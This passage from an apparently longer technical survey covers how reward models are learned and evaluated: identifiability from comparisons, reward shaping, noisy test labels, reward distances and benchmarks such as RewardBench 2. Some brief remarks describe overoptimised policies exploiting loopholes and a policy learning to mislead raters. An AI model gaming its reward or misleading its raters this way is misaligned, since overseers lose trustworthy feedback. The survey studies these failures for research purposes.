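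A chatbot's episode is a single answer, so adding a constant to the reward can't lengthen it. But raters compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the order of the answers to that prompt. A score of 2 on one prompt therefore need not mean the same as a 2 on another, and a rule that withheld every answer scoring below 2 would be arbitrary.

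Comparisons determine even less about reward models that learn a mean and a spread for each answer, since doubling all the means and spreads doesn't change which answers the model predicts people will prefer, or how often. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) removes these ambiguities by adding judgements of single answers against two fixed thresholds. If an answer's value exceeds 0 with probability 84% and 1 with probability 16%, its mean and standard deviation must both be 0.5.

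### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Some changes to a reward are harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied rewards of the form

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and the potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state, with 0 for states that end the episode. This is called potential-based shaping. Summed over an episode, the intermediate potentials cancel and only the one at the start remains.

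In the game, let the potential be 3 at the start and let $\gamma$ be 1. Quitting is then worth −3 and playing on is worth 2, so playing on is still better by 5. Shaping lowers the total for each option by 3 points, whereas the constant lowered it by 1 for the short option and 10 for the long one. Ng and colleagues proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, shaping and multiplying the reward by a positive number are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the best policy. A distance between two rewards should therefore ignore shaping.

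Potential-based shaping does affect comparisons of clips. A clip in which the agent moves from a state with potential 1 to one with potential 3 gains 2 points from shaping, and a clip in which it moves the other way loses 2. Comparing short clips of equal length can therefore reveal a difference that has no effect on the best policy, while hiding an added constant that reverses it.

How much a data set can reveal about a reward depends on what raters compare and how they err. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) works this out for unlimited data from a known environment.

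| Data | What the data leave open |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of segments of any length | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of whole episodes | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and rewards for unreachable steps |
| Error-free comparisons of segments | Scale and rewards for impossible steps; in some environments, also any change that keeps the order of single-step rewards and keeps zero at zero |
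| Choices between gambles over whole episodes | Scale, shaping as above, and rewards for unreachable steps |
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions best |

The problem with constants does not arise in the top row because Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between segments of any length, including a single step against an empty segment. How often a rater prefers one step of play to nothing would fix the reward's zero point. Few researchers ask raters that question, and Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of limits on segment length to future work. Their result also takes the rationality coefficient as known, which is why the comparisons in the top row determine scale.

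Error-free comparisons reveal less about a reward than noisy ones because they show only an order. Knox and colleagues describe a risky action that wins 11 points or loses 10 with equal probability, and a safe action worth 0. The risky action is better, averaging 0.5 points. If the win were worth 9, it would average −0.5 and the safe action would be better. In both cases, an infallible rater who sees single outcomes ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss last. A rater whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry model could in principle reveal the difference, by preferring the safe result to the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11 and once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. Asking raters to choose between the gamble and the safe action would take far fewer comparisons.

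A reward that works in one environment may also fail in another. Suppose that pushing a box on a slippery floor sends it left or right with equal probability. A reward of 0 for left and 2 for right gives the push the same average value as a reward of 1 for either direction, so data that depend only on the average value of actions can't distinguish the two rewards. On a new floor where the box always goes left, the push is worth 0 under the first reward and 1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can leave a learned reward practically unconstrained wherever the environment's responses have changed. Their result applies to demonstrations and also to regret-based comparisons, because regret is computed from the value of actions. Knox and colleagues' guarantee for regret therefore holds only in the environment where raters gave their labels.

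### When the test labels are wrong too

Held-out agreement is the share of unseen comparisons on which the reward model and the rater pick the same item. Let $a$ be the probability that the model picks the better item and $e$ the probability that the test label is wrong. If the model is no more likely to err on pairs that the rater got wrong, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

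If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a model that is right 90% of the time scores $0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25$, or 70%, and a perfect model scores 75%. Wrong labels therefore shrink the gap between good and bad models, here from 10 percentage points to 5, but don't change their order.

Errors in test labels can also make a method look more or less harmful than it is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) made half of the training labels random, and accuracy on a public benchmark fell from 84% to 76%. If a quarter of the benchmark's labels had also been wrong, the two scores would be about 67% and 63% by the formula, and the gap would shrink from 8 points to about 4. Experiments of this kind usually corrupt only the training labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) treats its unmodified test labels as reliable, but a developer whose training and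 test labels come from the same raters can't do that.

Solving the formula for $a$ gives $(\text{agreement} - e)/(1-2e)$, but the answer depends heavily on $e$. If agreement is 70%, the model is right 83% of the time when $e$ is 0.2 and 100% of the time when $e$ is 0.3. The corrected figure is also noisier. *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) calculates how many noisy test labels are worth one correct label when $e$ is known and errors are independent. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the formula above implies that one correct label is worth about 2.6 noisy labels when 10% of labels are wrong and about 9 when 25% are wrong.

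Rater and model errors are often not independent, because the pairs that confuse raters also confuse reward models. Suppose that half of the pairs are easy, and raters and the model always get them right. On the other half, raters guess and the model is right 80% of the time. Overall, the model is right 90% of the time and a quarter of the labels are wrong, as before, but agreement is now 75%, the same as for a perfect model, because any model agrees with random guesses half the time. Raters who follow the Bradley-Terry formula make errors of this type, sometimes many. When Aouad and colleagues simulated such a rater, 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones, so a perfect reward model would have agreed with only about 66% of the labels.

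Shared bias is worse because it can reverse the order of two models. Suppose raters always choose the longer answer, and the longer answer is the worse one in a quarter of the test pairs. The perfect model still scores 75%, while a model that only measures length scores 100%, although it is right 75% of the time. The correction formula would put the length model's accuracy at 150%, which shows that something is wrong. Under independence, no model can be expected to score above $1-e$ when $e$ is below one half, so a clearly higher score is a sign of shared errors. This check requires a separate estimate of $e$.

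Work on other kinds of test data suggests that both effects occur. Cormack and Kołcz, in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, found that labels from email users had higher error rates than the best filters, including filters trained on such labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten data sets. On the mislabelled examples, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. Correcting the errors did not change the overall ranking of models. By contrast, *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026), which concerns systems that turn questions into database queries, found only a weak correlation between rankings before and after correction.

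A small difference between models on a noisy test can be real. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) points out that a wrong label counts against all the models, so part of its effect cancels when they are compared. In a simulation with 15% of labels corrupted, treating the errors as separate for each model overstated the uncertainty in the gap between two models by a factor of two to three.

### Checks without a reference reward

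Asking raters the same question twice gives an estimate of $e$. If slips are random, the two choices match with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$, so a match rate of 62.5% implies that $e$ is 0.25. But a rater who always chooses the longer answer will make the same choice both times, and $e$ will seem to be zero.

Experts with more time or better tools can catch errors that ordinary raters repeat. If they relabeled a random sample of 200 test pairs, a measured accuracy of 75% would have a standard error of about three points. Sending them only the pairs on which the reward model and the rater disagree would save money, but in the example with length there are no such pairs, so the experts would never see the problem. Experts can also share the raters' bias, and on a question of taste their judgment has no more authority than that of the people who will use the system.

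Two independent groups of raters make it possible to estimate accuracy without any correct labels. Let $c$ be twice the agreement between two sources, minus one. If all errors are independent, the model's accuracy $a_M$ satisfies

$$2a_M - 1 = \sqrt{\frac{c_{1M}\,c_{2M}}{c_{12}}},$$

where 1 and 2 are the groups and $M$ is the model. Suppose the groups agree with each other on 62% of pairs, and the model agrees with one on 74% and with the other on 66%. The values of $c$ are 0.24, 0.48 and 0.32, so the right-hand side is 0.8 and the model is right 90% of the time. The square root also has a negative solution, so one has to assume that most sources beat chance, as in the sign problem that Hosseini and colleagues faced.

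With a fourth source, one can repeat the calculation for each set of three. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) conjectures that the results are consistent only when errors are nearly independent, and its experiments with four classifiers fit this conjecture. But the results will also be consistent if all four sources judge mainly by length and differ only in random slips. The calculation then measures how well each source identifies the longer answer.

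Changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two answers, can reveal some biases. *Cheems* (2025) found that GPT-4o generally preferred whichever answer came later, while human raters had no significant preference for a position. Both tended to favour longer answers when the difference in length was moderate. Swapping the order would reveal the position bias but not the length bias. A reward model that gives every answer the same score would pass any test of this kind, so evaluators also need evidence that the model can tell good answers from bad ones. They also have to decide what shouldn't matter, which can depend on the answer, since a numbered list may be decoration in one and help the reader in another.

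For text, researchers can count features that a reward model might rely on. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type, among others. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that suspect features had an average correlation of +0.36 with trained models' preferences, compared with −0.12 for human preferences, so the models' preferences did not simply reflect those of their raters. Such counts cover only features that someone thought to measure. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), suppressing one measured feature can redirect optimisation towards others that correlate with it. The paper also cites work in which reducing reliance on length lowered agreement with raters. Agreement alone can't show whether the raters were biased towards long answers or whether those answers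 contained more of what they needed.

A sharper test uses only pairs on which style and human preference conflict. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects pairs from Chatbot Arena votes in which the losing answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the winning one and has at least as much formatting. A model that always prefers the longer answer would get every pair wrong. But selecting pairs by their labels also raises the share of mistaken votes. Suppose the longer answer is better in 80% of pairs and 10% of votes are mistakes. The shorter answer then wins 26% of votes, and 31% of those wins are mistakes. The test would also give a perfect score to a model that always prefers the shorter answer.

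Experimenters don't need to trust a rater when they plant test cases, because they already know the right answer. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) planted false labels among 71,600 training pairs. In 0.7% of pairs, the label marked a version in bold type as better than identical plain text, and in another 1.4% it marked a version formatted as a list as better. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model then scored bold versions higher 89% of the time and lists higher 92.5% of the time. These few labels had a large effect because nothing else differs within a planted pair and they all shift the reward in the same direction. Biases in natural data are mixed with differences in content, so they may be weaker and harder to find. Planted cases also test only for flaws that their designer thought of.

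### Scoring methods against a simulator's reward

Most of the robot experiments described so far avoid these difficulties by using a simulator's reward as the reference reward. They show that, if raters judge by that reward and make the specified errors, the method recovers enough of it to train an agent of the measured quality. Researchers can also change the flip rate while holding everything else fixed, and can see when true quality falls while the learned reward rises.

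The results depend on choices that cannot be made with real raters. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) scales the reward so that the better behaviour wins a comparison 90% of the time on average. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) follows the scheme in *B-Pref* and alters 16% or 28% of scripted labels to make them more like those of real people. Matching the number of human errors this way does not reproduce their pattern. Knox and colleagues chose learning rates by how often the resulting policies came close to the best return under the true reward on 30 grid worlds. They replaced those 30 for the final test, so the comparison was fair, but a developer without a true reward couldn't have tuned the method that way.

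The tasks are also a biased sample, because each has a reward that somebody was able to write. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward for the simulated walking robot as a sum of a bonus for staying up, a reward for moving forward and a penalty for effort. Recovering this sum from comparisons does not show that a method can learn what makes a kitchen tidy or an explanation clear, where the relevant features may be unknown and raters may disagree about them.

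Replacing the script with people removes only some of these doubts. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human labels across seven sets of recordings. Most of the difference came from two sets of walking recordings, and the score on one of them fell from 108.1 to 90.8. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) also tests learning from crowd labels, and suggests that such labels may mix several preferences that its algorithms struggle to capture. Its main experiments could not have revealed this problem because their labels were based on summed reward. Some human tests also give raters help that they would not normally have. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers saw each segment's total reward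 displayed above the clip as a reference.

All these human tests still use the simulator's reward to score the agent. If raters prefer a smooth walk to a fast one and the agent learns to walk smoothly, its score falls, and this looks like a failure to learn even though the agent did what its raters wanted. A low score with scripted labels is better evidence of a failure to learn, because the script bases its labels on the same reward used for scoring. It still doesn't prove that the method would fail with human labels, since on Enduro the agent learned more from human labels than from scripted ones.

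## Whether a reward model's test score predicts the trained agent

Developers choosing among reward models want to predict which one will train the best agent before they train any. They can measure how often each model agrees with human preferences on held-out comparisons, but two models with the same agreement rate can train very different agents. The agreement rate weights every comparison equally, whereas an agent learns to repeat whatever behavior the reward model scores highest, so errors in scoring that behavior affect the agent more.

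### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Shaping can make it misleading to compare a learned reward with a reference reward by correlating their values over many steps. Suppose a robot moves between a hall and a kitchen, and each step of delay halves the value of a reward. One reward function gives 1 for every step that ends in the kitchen. Another gives 2 for every step that starts there. The second gives twice as much but one step later, so the delay cancels the difference and the same behaviour is best under both. Yet for the steps hall to hall, hall to kitchen, kitchen to hall and kitchen to kitchen, the first gives 0, 1, 0, 1 and the second gives 0, 0, 2, 2, so their correlation is zero.

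Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, remove the shaping first. Their distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), converts each reward $r$ to

$$C(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb E\big[\gamma\, r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma\, r(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are two states and an action drawn independently at random. A potential that changes the reward for a step changes these averages by the opposite amount, so it cancels. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two converted rewards over a chosen sample of steps. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling a reward changes nothing.

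The table applies this to the robot and includes a third reward, which is 1 only when the robot enters the kitchen from the hall. Each cell shows the original reward, then the converted one.

| Step | Pays 1 for ending in the kitchen | Pays 2 for starting in the kitchen | Pays 1 for entering the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 → −0.5 | 0 → −0.5 | 0 → −0.375 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 → 0.5 | 0 → 0.5 | 1 → 0.375 |
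| Kitchen to hall | 0 → −0.5 | 2 → −0.5 | 0 → 0.125 |
| Kitchen to kitchen | 1 → 0.5 | 2 → 0.5 | 0 → −0.125 |

Under the second reward, the step from hall to kitchen has an original reward of 0. Steps from the kitchen average 2, or 1 after discounting, and steps from the hall average 0. The overall average is 1, or 0.5 after discounting, so the converted reward is $0 + 1 - 0 - 0.5 = 0.5$. The first two rewards convert to the same numbers, so the distance between them is 0. The third has a correlation of 0.45 with the first and a distance of 0.53. An agent that maximises the third reward keeps walking in and out of the kitchen. Starting from the hall, it gets 1.33 under the first reward, while an agent that stays in the kitchen gets 2.

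The result depends on which steps go into the sample. With only the two steps that start in the hall, the distance between the first and third rewards would also be 0, because they disagree only about what to do in the kitchen. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend a broad sample of plausible steps. They prove that an agent trained to the optimum on one reward $r_B$ loses at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert r_A \rVert}{1-\gamma}\; d_{\text{EPIC}}(r_A, r_B)$$

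under the other reward $r_A$. Here $\lVert r_A\rVert$ is the typical size of the reward, and $K$ grows when the best policies often take steps that are rare in the sample. In the kitchen example the limit comes to about 48, although no policy can earn more than 2. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that the loss vanishes as the distance approaches zero, even in environments where the agent didn't train.

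EPIC's conversion pairs states at random, so it uses the rewards of impossible steps, such as a robot jumping from the hall to another building. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward model gives these steps inaccurate values because it was not trained on anything like them. The paper's alternative uses a model of the environment to keep the steps closer to realistic ones.

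### Bounds in both directions

*STARC* (2023) describes a family of distances with stronger guarantees. After converting the rewards, one divides each by its length as a vector, measures the distance between the results and halves it, according to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). With EPIC's conversion and all four steps counted equally, this again gives 0.53 for the kitchen example. Unlike EPIC's, STARC's conversion takes into account how the environment responds to actions. On the slippery floor described earlier, where a pushed box goes left or right with equal probability, rewards of 0 and 2 rank policies exactly as rewards of 1 and 1 do, so the STARC distance between them is zero. EPIC still separates them because they could rank policies differently if the floor changed.

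If an agent switches to a policy that does at least as well under the learned reward, STARC guarantees that its true return falls by at most a constant times the distance between the learned and true rewards. The fall is measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns. This holds for any two policies, so it covers agents that stop training before they reach the optimum. STARC also provides a lower bound, so a large distance implies that some such switch substantially reduces the true return. Gleave and colleagues had argued that no distance can provide a lower bound for every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same return, so even a terrible learned reward does no harm. STARC avoids this problem because it measures distance for a fixed environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement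 Learning* (2024) explains that, because of the two bounds, the distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

Both distances require a trusted reward for comparison. When there is none, Gleave and colleagues suggest training a stand-in on a large set of human data. A reward model's distance to the true reward is then at most its distance to the stand-in plus the stand-in's distance to the true reward, which nobody can measure. They also suggest grouping reward models that lie close together, since a result that several methods reach independently is more likely to be right, unless the models share a bias.

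### Comparing rankings of whole trajectories

A person's ranking can take the place of the trusted reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, define the trajectory alignment coefficient as

$$\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

A trajectory is everything that happens in an episode. $P$ is the number of trajectory pairs that the reward and the rater put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ the number tied only for the rater. The result runs from −1 to 1. Without ties it equals twice the agreement, minus one, so wrong labels distort it just as they do held-out agreement.

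Suppose a reward gives a car 10 for arriving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A driver who crashes one time in ten averages 4, so the reward ranks that driver above the parked car. Most people would rather leave the car parked. The four options (arriving safely, the unreliable driver, staying parked and crashing) form six pairs. The reward and the person agree on five of them, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6$, or 0.67. Without the unreliable driver, the coefficient would be 1 for any crash penalty, because the reward and the person would both rank arriving above parking and parking above crashing. Only a comparison that involves risk shows that the penalty should be more than 90.

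Shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged if the trajectories in each pair start from the same state, or from the same distribution of states. Otherwise, the potential of the starting state adds a different amount to each trajectory and can reverse their order. Many of the clips that raters usually compare don't meet this condition, because they begin wherever the agent happened to be.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners. Participants chose which of two rewards would train the better agent in a small grid world where the agent must eat and drink. They chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw both the coefficient and a plot of the rankings. The "expert" ranking of 12 trajectories came from the task's own score, so it contained no human error. Participants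 were also faster on average with the coefficient, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the timings exclude the time needed to rank the trajectories.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave practitioners the harder job of setting eight reward weights for a simulated moon landing. All 11 participants could see 15 of the 148 pairs of clips that one of the researchers had labelled by hand, along with the returns that their weights gave to each clip. Six of them also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was significant, but the groups were small. The standard error of 20 points in the group without the coefficient implies that one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four almost never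 did.

Participants changed their weights more than 40 times on average, so the researchers also turned the coefficient into a training loss called Soft-TAC:

$$1 - \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G_{\text{preferred}} - G_{\text{other}})\big),$$

where $G$ is a trajectory's return under the reward model. With $\alpha = 1/2$, this is exactly twice the absolute error that Cheng and colleagues tried in PEBBLE, so it protects against wrong labels in the same way. Reward models trained with it did as well as or better than those trained with the usual loss on three simulated tasks. The researchers prove that label noise does not change the best solution, even when some pairs are noisier than others. For two possible labels, this requires a flip rate below one half on every pair, so it would not help with hidden errors that mislead most raters.

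*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* uses the coefficient as its main measure of success. Its method learns a reward from comparisons of imagined outcomes, such as a long lockdown with few critical cases versus a short one with many. In one test, a language model labelled the outcomes according to a written description of the goal. On an insulin-dosing task, the learned reward scored 0.85 when compared with the reference reward, while a reward that a language model wrote directly from the same description scored 0.27. On one traffic goal, the learned reward scored about zero and the directly written reward scored 0.27.

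The paper trains no agents on these rewards because training on such long tasks takes a lot of compute. It argues that the coefficient is more informative anyway, since it takes all trajectories into account instead of only the best. For the same reason, the coefficient can be high even when an agent trained on the reward could behave badly. The paper ranks 500 trajectories, which form 124,750 pairs. If a reward put 499 trajectories in the right order but ranked the worst one first, only 499 pairs would be wrong and the coefficient would be 0.992. An agent that learned to repeat the top-ranked trajectory would then repeat the worst of the 500.

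*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used up to 400 comparisons to test how well the coefficient predicted preferences between trained agents in a racing game, and found it reliable only above a certain number of comparisons. The paper's design process had collected 10 comparisons per round for at most four rounds, probably too few for the coefficient to help much.

### Benchmarks for language reward models

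Most benchmarks for language reward models measure whether the model scores a better answer above a worse one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts with several answers each, and for most prompts exactly one of four answers is right. Random guessing would pick the right answer on 25% of those prompts. A reward model that scores the right answer above each wrong one 90% of the time would pick it on only 73% of them if its errors were independent.

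About 70% of the benchmark's prompts come from previously unpublished conversations between people and chatbots, so models are less likely to have trained on them. To avoid disputes about taste, the benchmark uses answers whose correctness can be checked. Programs check whether an answer follows an instruction such as avoiding the letter "u". For factual questions, two language models must agree on whether an answer is accurate. People checked every mathematics problem. One part of the test has questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model must score right answers such as "red" and "green" above every wrong answer, and it gains credit if the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the gap between the best- and worst-scoring right answers.

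Malik and colleagues then tested 113 reward models on best-of-n selection. A language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven public tests, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their picks. The reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation more likely than it would be among only the best ones.

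The results were different for reinforcement learning. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter language model, Tulu 3 SFT, against 17 of the reward models and scored the resulting policies on nine tasks. Very weak reward models produced weak policies. But suitable reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, so even a difference of almost 19 points was almost useless for predicting which policy would perform better.

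Some of the highest-scoring reward models trained poor policies. These reward models started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy started from a different model descended from the same base. Policies also did worse when the reward model had been trained on different kinds of prompts from theirs. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not close the gap. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to a model from their own policy's family, instead of downloading the reward model itself. For each reward model, they report the best checkpoint from several settings, so their results show what was achievable with some tuning.

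Best-of-16 selection resembles the benchmark because the reward model only has to choose among answers that an ordinary model wrote. This selection can move the policy by a KL divergence of at most about 1.8. Reinforcement learning can move it much further, until it writes answers that no benchmark contains, which makes overoptimisation a danger. Using several benchmarks wouldn't necessarily help. Across the 17 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with scores on the other benchmarks the team tried, and those benchmarks predicted the results of reinforcement learning no better.

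*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion in a synthetic setting. Reward model accuracy had only a weak positive correlation with the quality of the trained policy, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. The way they measured accuracy also changed how well it predicted policy quality.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, chose their measures by checking them against human judgements of trained policies. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), contains human votes from Chatbot Arena and right and wrong answers to five public tests. They used DPO to train copies of a language model, each on a different reward model's preferences, then had people on a public platform compare the resulting chatbots. A reward model's agreement with human votes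 predicted these results better than its ability to recognise correct answers. This is plausible because the final judges were also voters, but a reward model could then score better by sharing a bias common to both groups.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between them. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training is slow if the reward model gives a policy's answers nearly equal scores, however accurately it ranks them.

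Suppose a policy chooses between a better and a worse answer, giving the better one with probability $p$. Let $\theta$ be the log odds of the better answer and $\Delta$ the gap between the scores. The gradient of the expected reward is then

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,\mathbb E[r] = p(1-p)\,\Delta.$$

Reward model A scores the better answer higher on every prompt, but only by 0.02. Reward model B scores the better answer higher by 2 on 90% of prompts and lower by 2 on the rest. Both policies start with a probability of $p = 0.5$ of giving the better answer and take ten gradient steps of size 1 on each prompt. The policy trained on A then gives the better answer 51% of the time. The policy trained on B gives it 94% of the time on prompts where B is right and 6% where B is wrong, which averages 85%. With enough further training, the policy trained on A would do better, because it would approach 100%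 while the other would approach 90%.

The variance of the reward, $p(1-p)\Delta^2$, also depends on the policy. If another language model gives the better answer only one time in a thousand, its gradient under B starts at 0.002 instead of 0.5. So the same reward model can train one policy quickly and another very slowly, which Razin and colleagues also prove. This might partly explain why a reward model's family mattered in Malik and colleagues' experiments, although those experiments didn't test this explanation.

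A developer could multiply A's scores by 100, and the first gradient steps would then be as large as B's. Some algorithms do something similar automatically, such as GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for language models, which divides rewards by their spread within each group of answers. Rescaling can't help if the useful gaps are small compared with random differences between the scores, because it enlarges both. Rescaling also weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward. The size of the gaps doesn't affect best-of-n selection, which picks the highest-scoring answer however small its lead. This may be another reason why accuracy predicts best-of-n results so well.

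### Training the policy and asking new raters

The most direct test is to train a policy on each reward model and have people who did not label the training data compare the results. PPE did this to calibrate its benchmark. Training is the main expense for most developers, because every candidate reward model needs its own run. One run is also not enough to distinguish the reward model's effect from chance. In *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026), repeating a run with a different random seed typically changed the gain in reward by 12% with GRPO and 17% with DPO.

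The votes also cost money. If raters prefer one policy 55% of the time, its five-point lead over an even split reaches twice its standard error after 400 votes. If a fifth of the votes are flipped at random, the expected lead shrinks to three points and reaching that threshold takes about 1,100 votes. At Lambert's prices, those votes cost at least $1,100 for a single pair of policies.

A trained agent's performance depends on both the reward model and the algorithm that trained on it. Gleave and colleagues point out that a good reward looks bad if the algorithm fails to optimise it. A bad reward can also look good if the tests miss the situations it gets wrong. Suppose a delivery robot should use the front door if possible, the side door otherwise, and never leave a parcel in the road. If the reward model ranks the road above the side door, the robot will behave correctly while the front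 door is open but leave parcels in the road when it is locked. Comparing the learned reward directly with the intended one would reveal this mistake, even if the front door was never locked during testing.

Using new raters doesn't remove the errors they share with the old ones, so a policy that has learned to mislead the old raters will probably mislead the new ones too. Tests with known answers, such as the nine tasks in *RewardBench 2*, avoid this problem in mathematics and programming.

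### Predicting the policy without training it

Hamidieh and colleagues try to show what reinforcement learning would produce without running it. Their method combines policies that developers have already trained from the same starting model on other rewards. It relies on the exact solution behind DPO, in which the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, up to a normalising constant. If a new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, the best policy for it multiplies the corresponding changes in probability:

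$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\prod_k\left(\frac{\pi_k(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{\alpha_k}.$$

Suppose the starting model gives a long correct answer and a short wrong one equally often. Training for correctness multiplies the odds of the long answer by 8, and training for brevity halves them. Training on the sum of the two rewards should multiply the odds by 4, so the trained model would give the long answer 80% of the time.

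To find the weights $\alpha_k$, the program scores a small sample of answers with the new reward and fits those scores to the old policies' changes in log probability. Testing the fit on held-back answers shows how much of the new reward the old policies can express. The program then generates new answers by applying the formula at each word. This is an approximation, because the exact formula applies to complete answers.

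When the new reward combined correctness and length on mathematics problems, the predicted accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the trained policy's, and the predicted average length was within 15 tokens. Predictions were harder to make for rewards outside the old set. Hamidieh and colleagues counted a prediction as failed if it recovered less than half of the gain in reward and was no closer to the trained policy than the starting model was. On programmed rewards and ten public reward models, predictions failed in 3 of the 23 cases where the held-back answers had suggested a good fit, and in 15 of the 27 others. For the DPO policies, predictions often matched the reward but not the behaviour.

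In one experiment close to a developer's problem, researchers used policies trained on five smaller reward models to predict the result of training on an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the same family. The prediction matched the gain in reward and was closer to the trained policy than the policy from a second training run was. Predictions based on policies trained on other groups' reward models recovered less of the gain.

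The language models in these tests had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the method needs a stock of trained policies. The most serious limitation is that the weights come from a small sample of ordinary answers, which probably won't include loopholes, the rare answers that the reward model greatly overrates. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that their prediction could fail in such cases even when the fit looks good, and they have not tested whether the method predicts rare failures.
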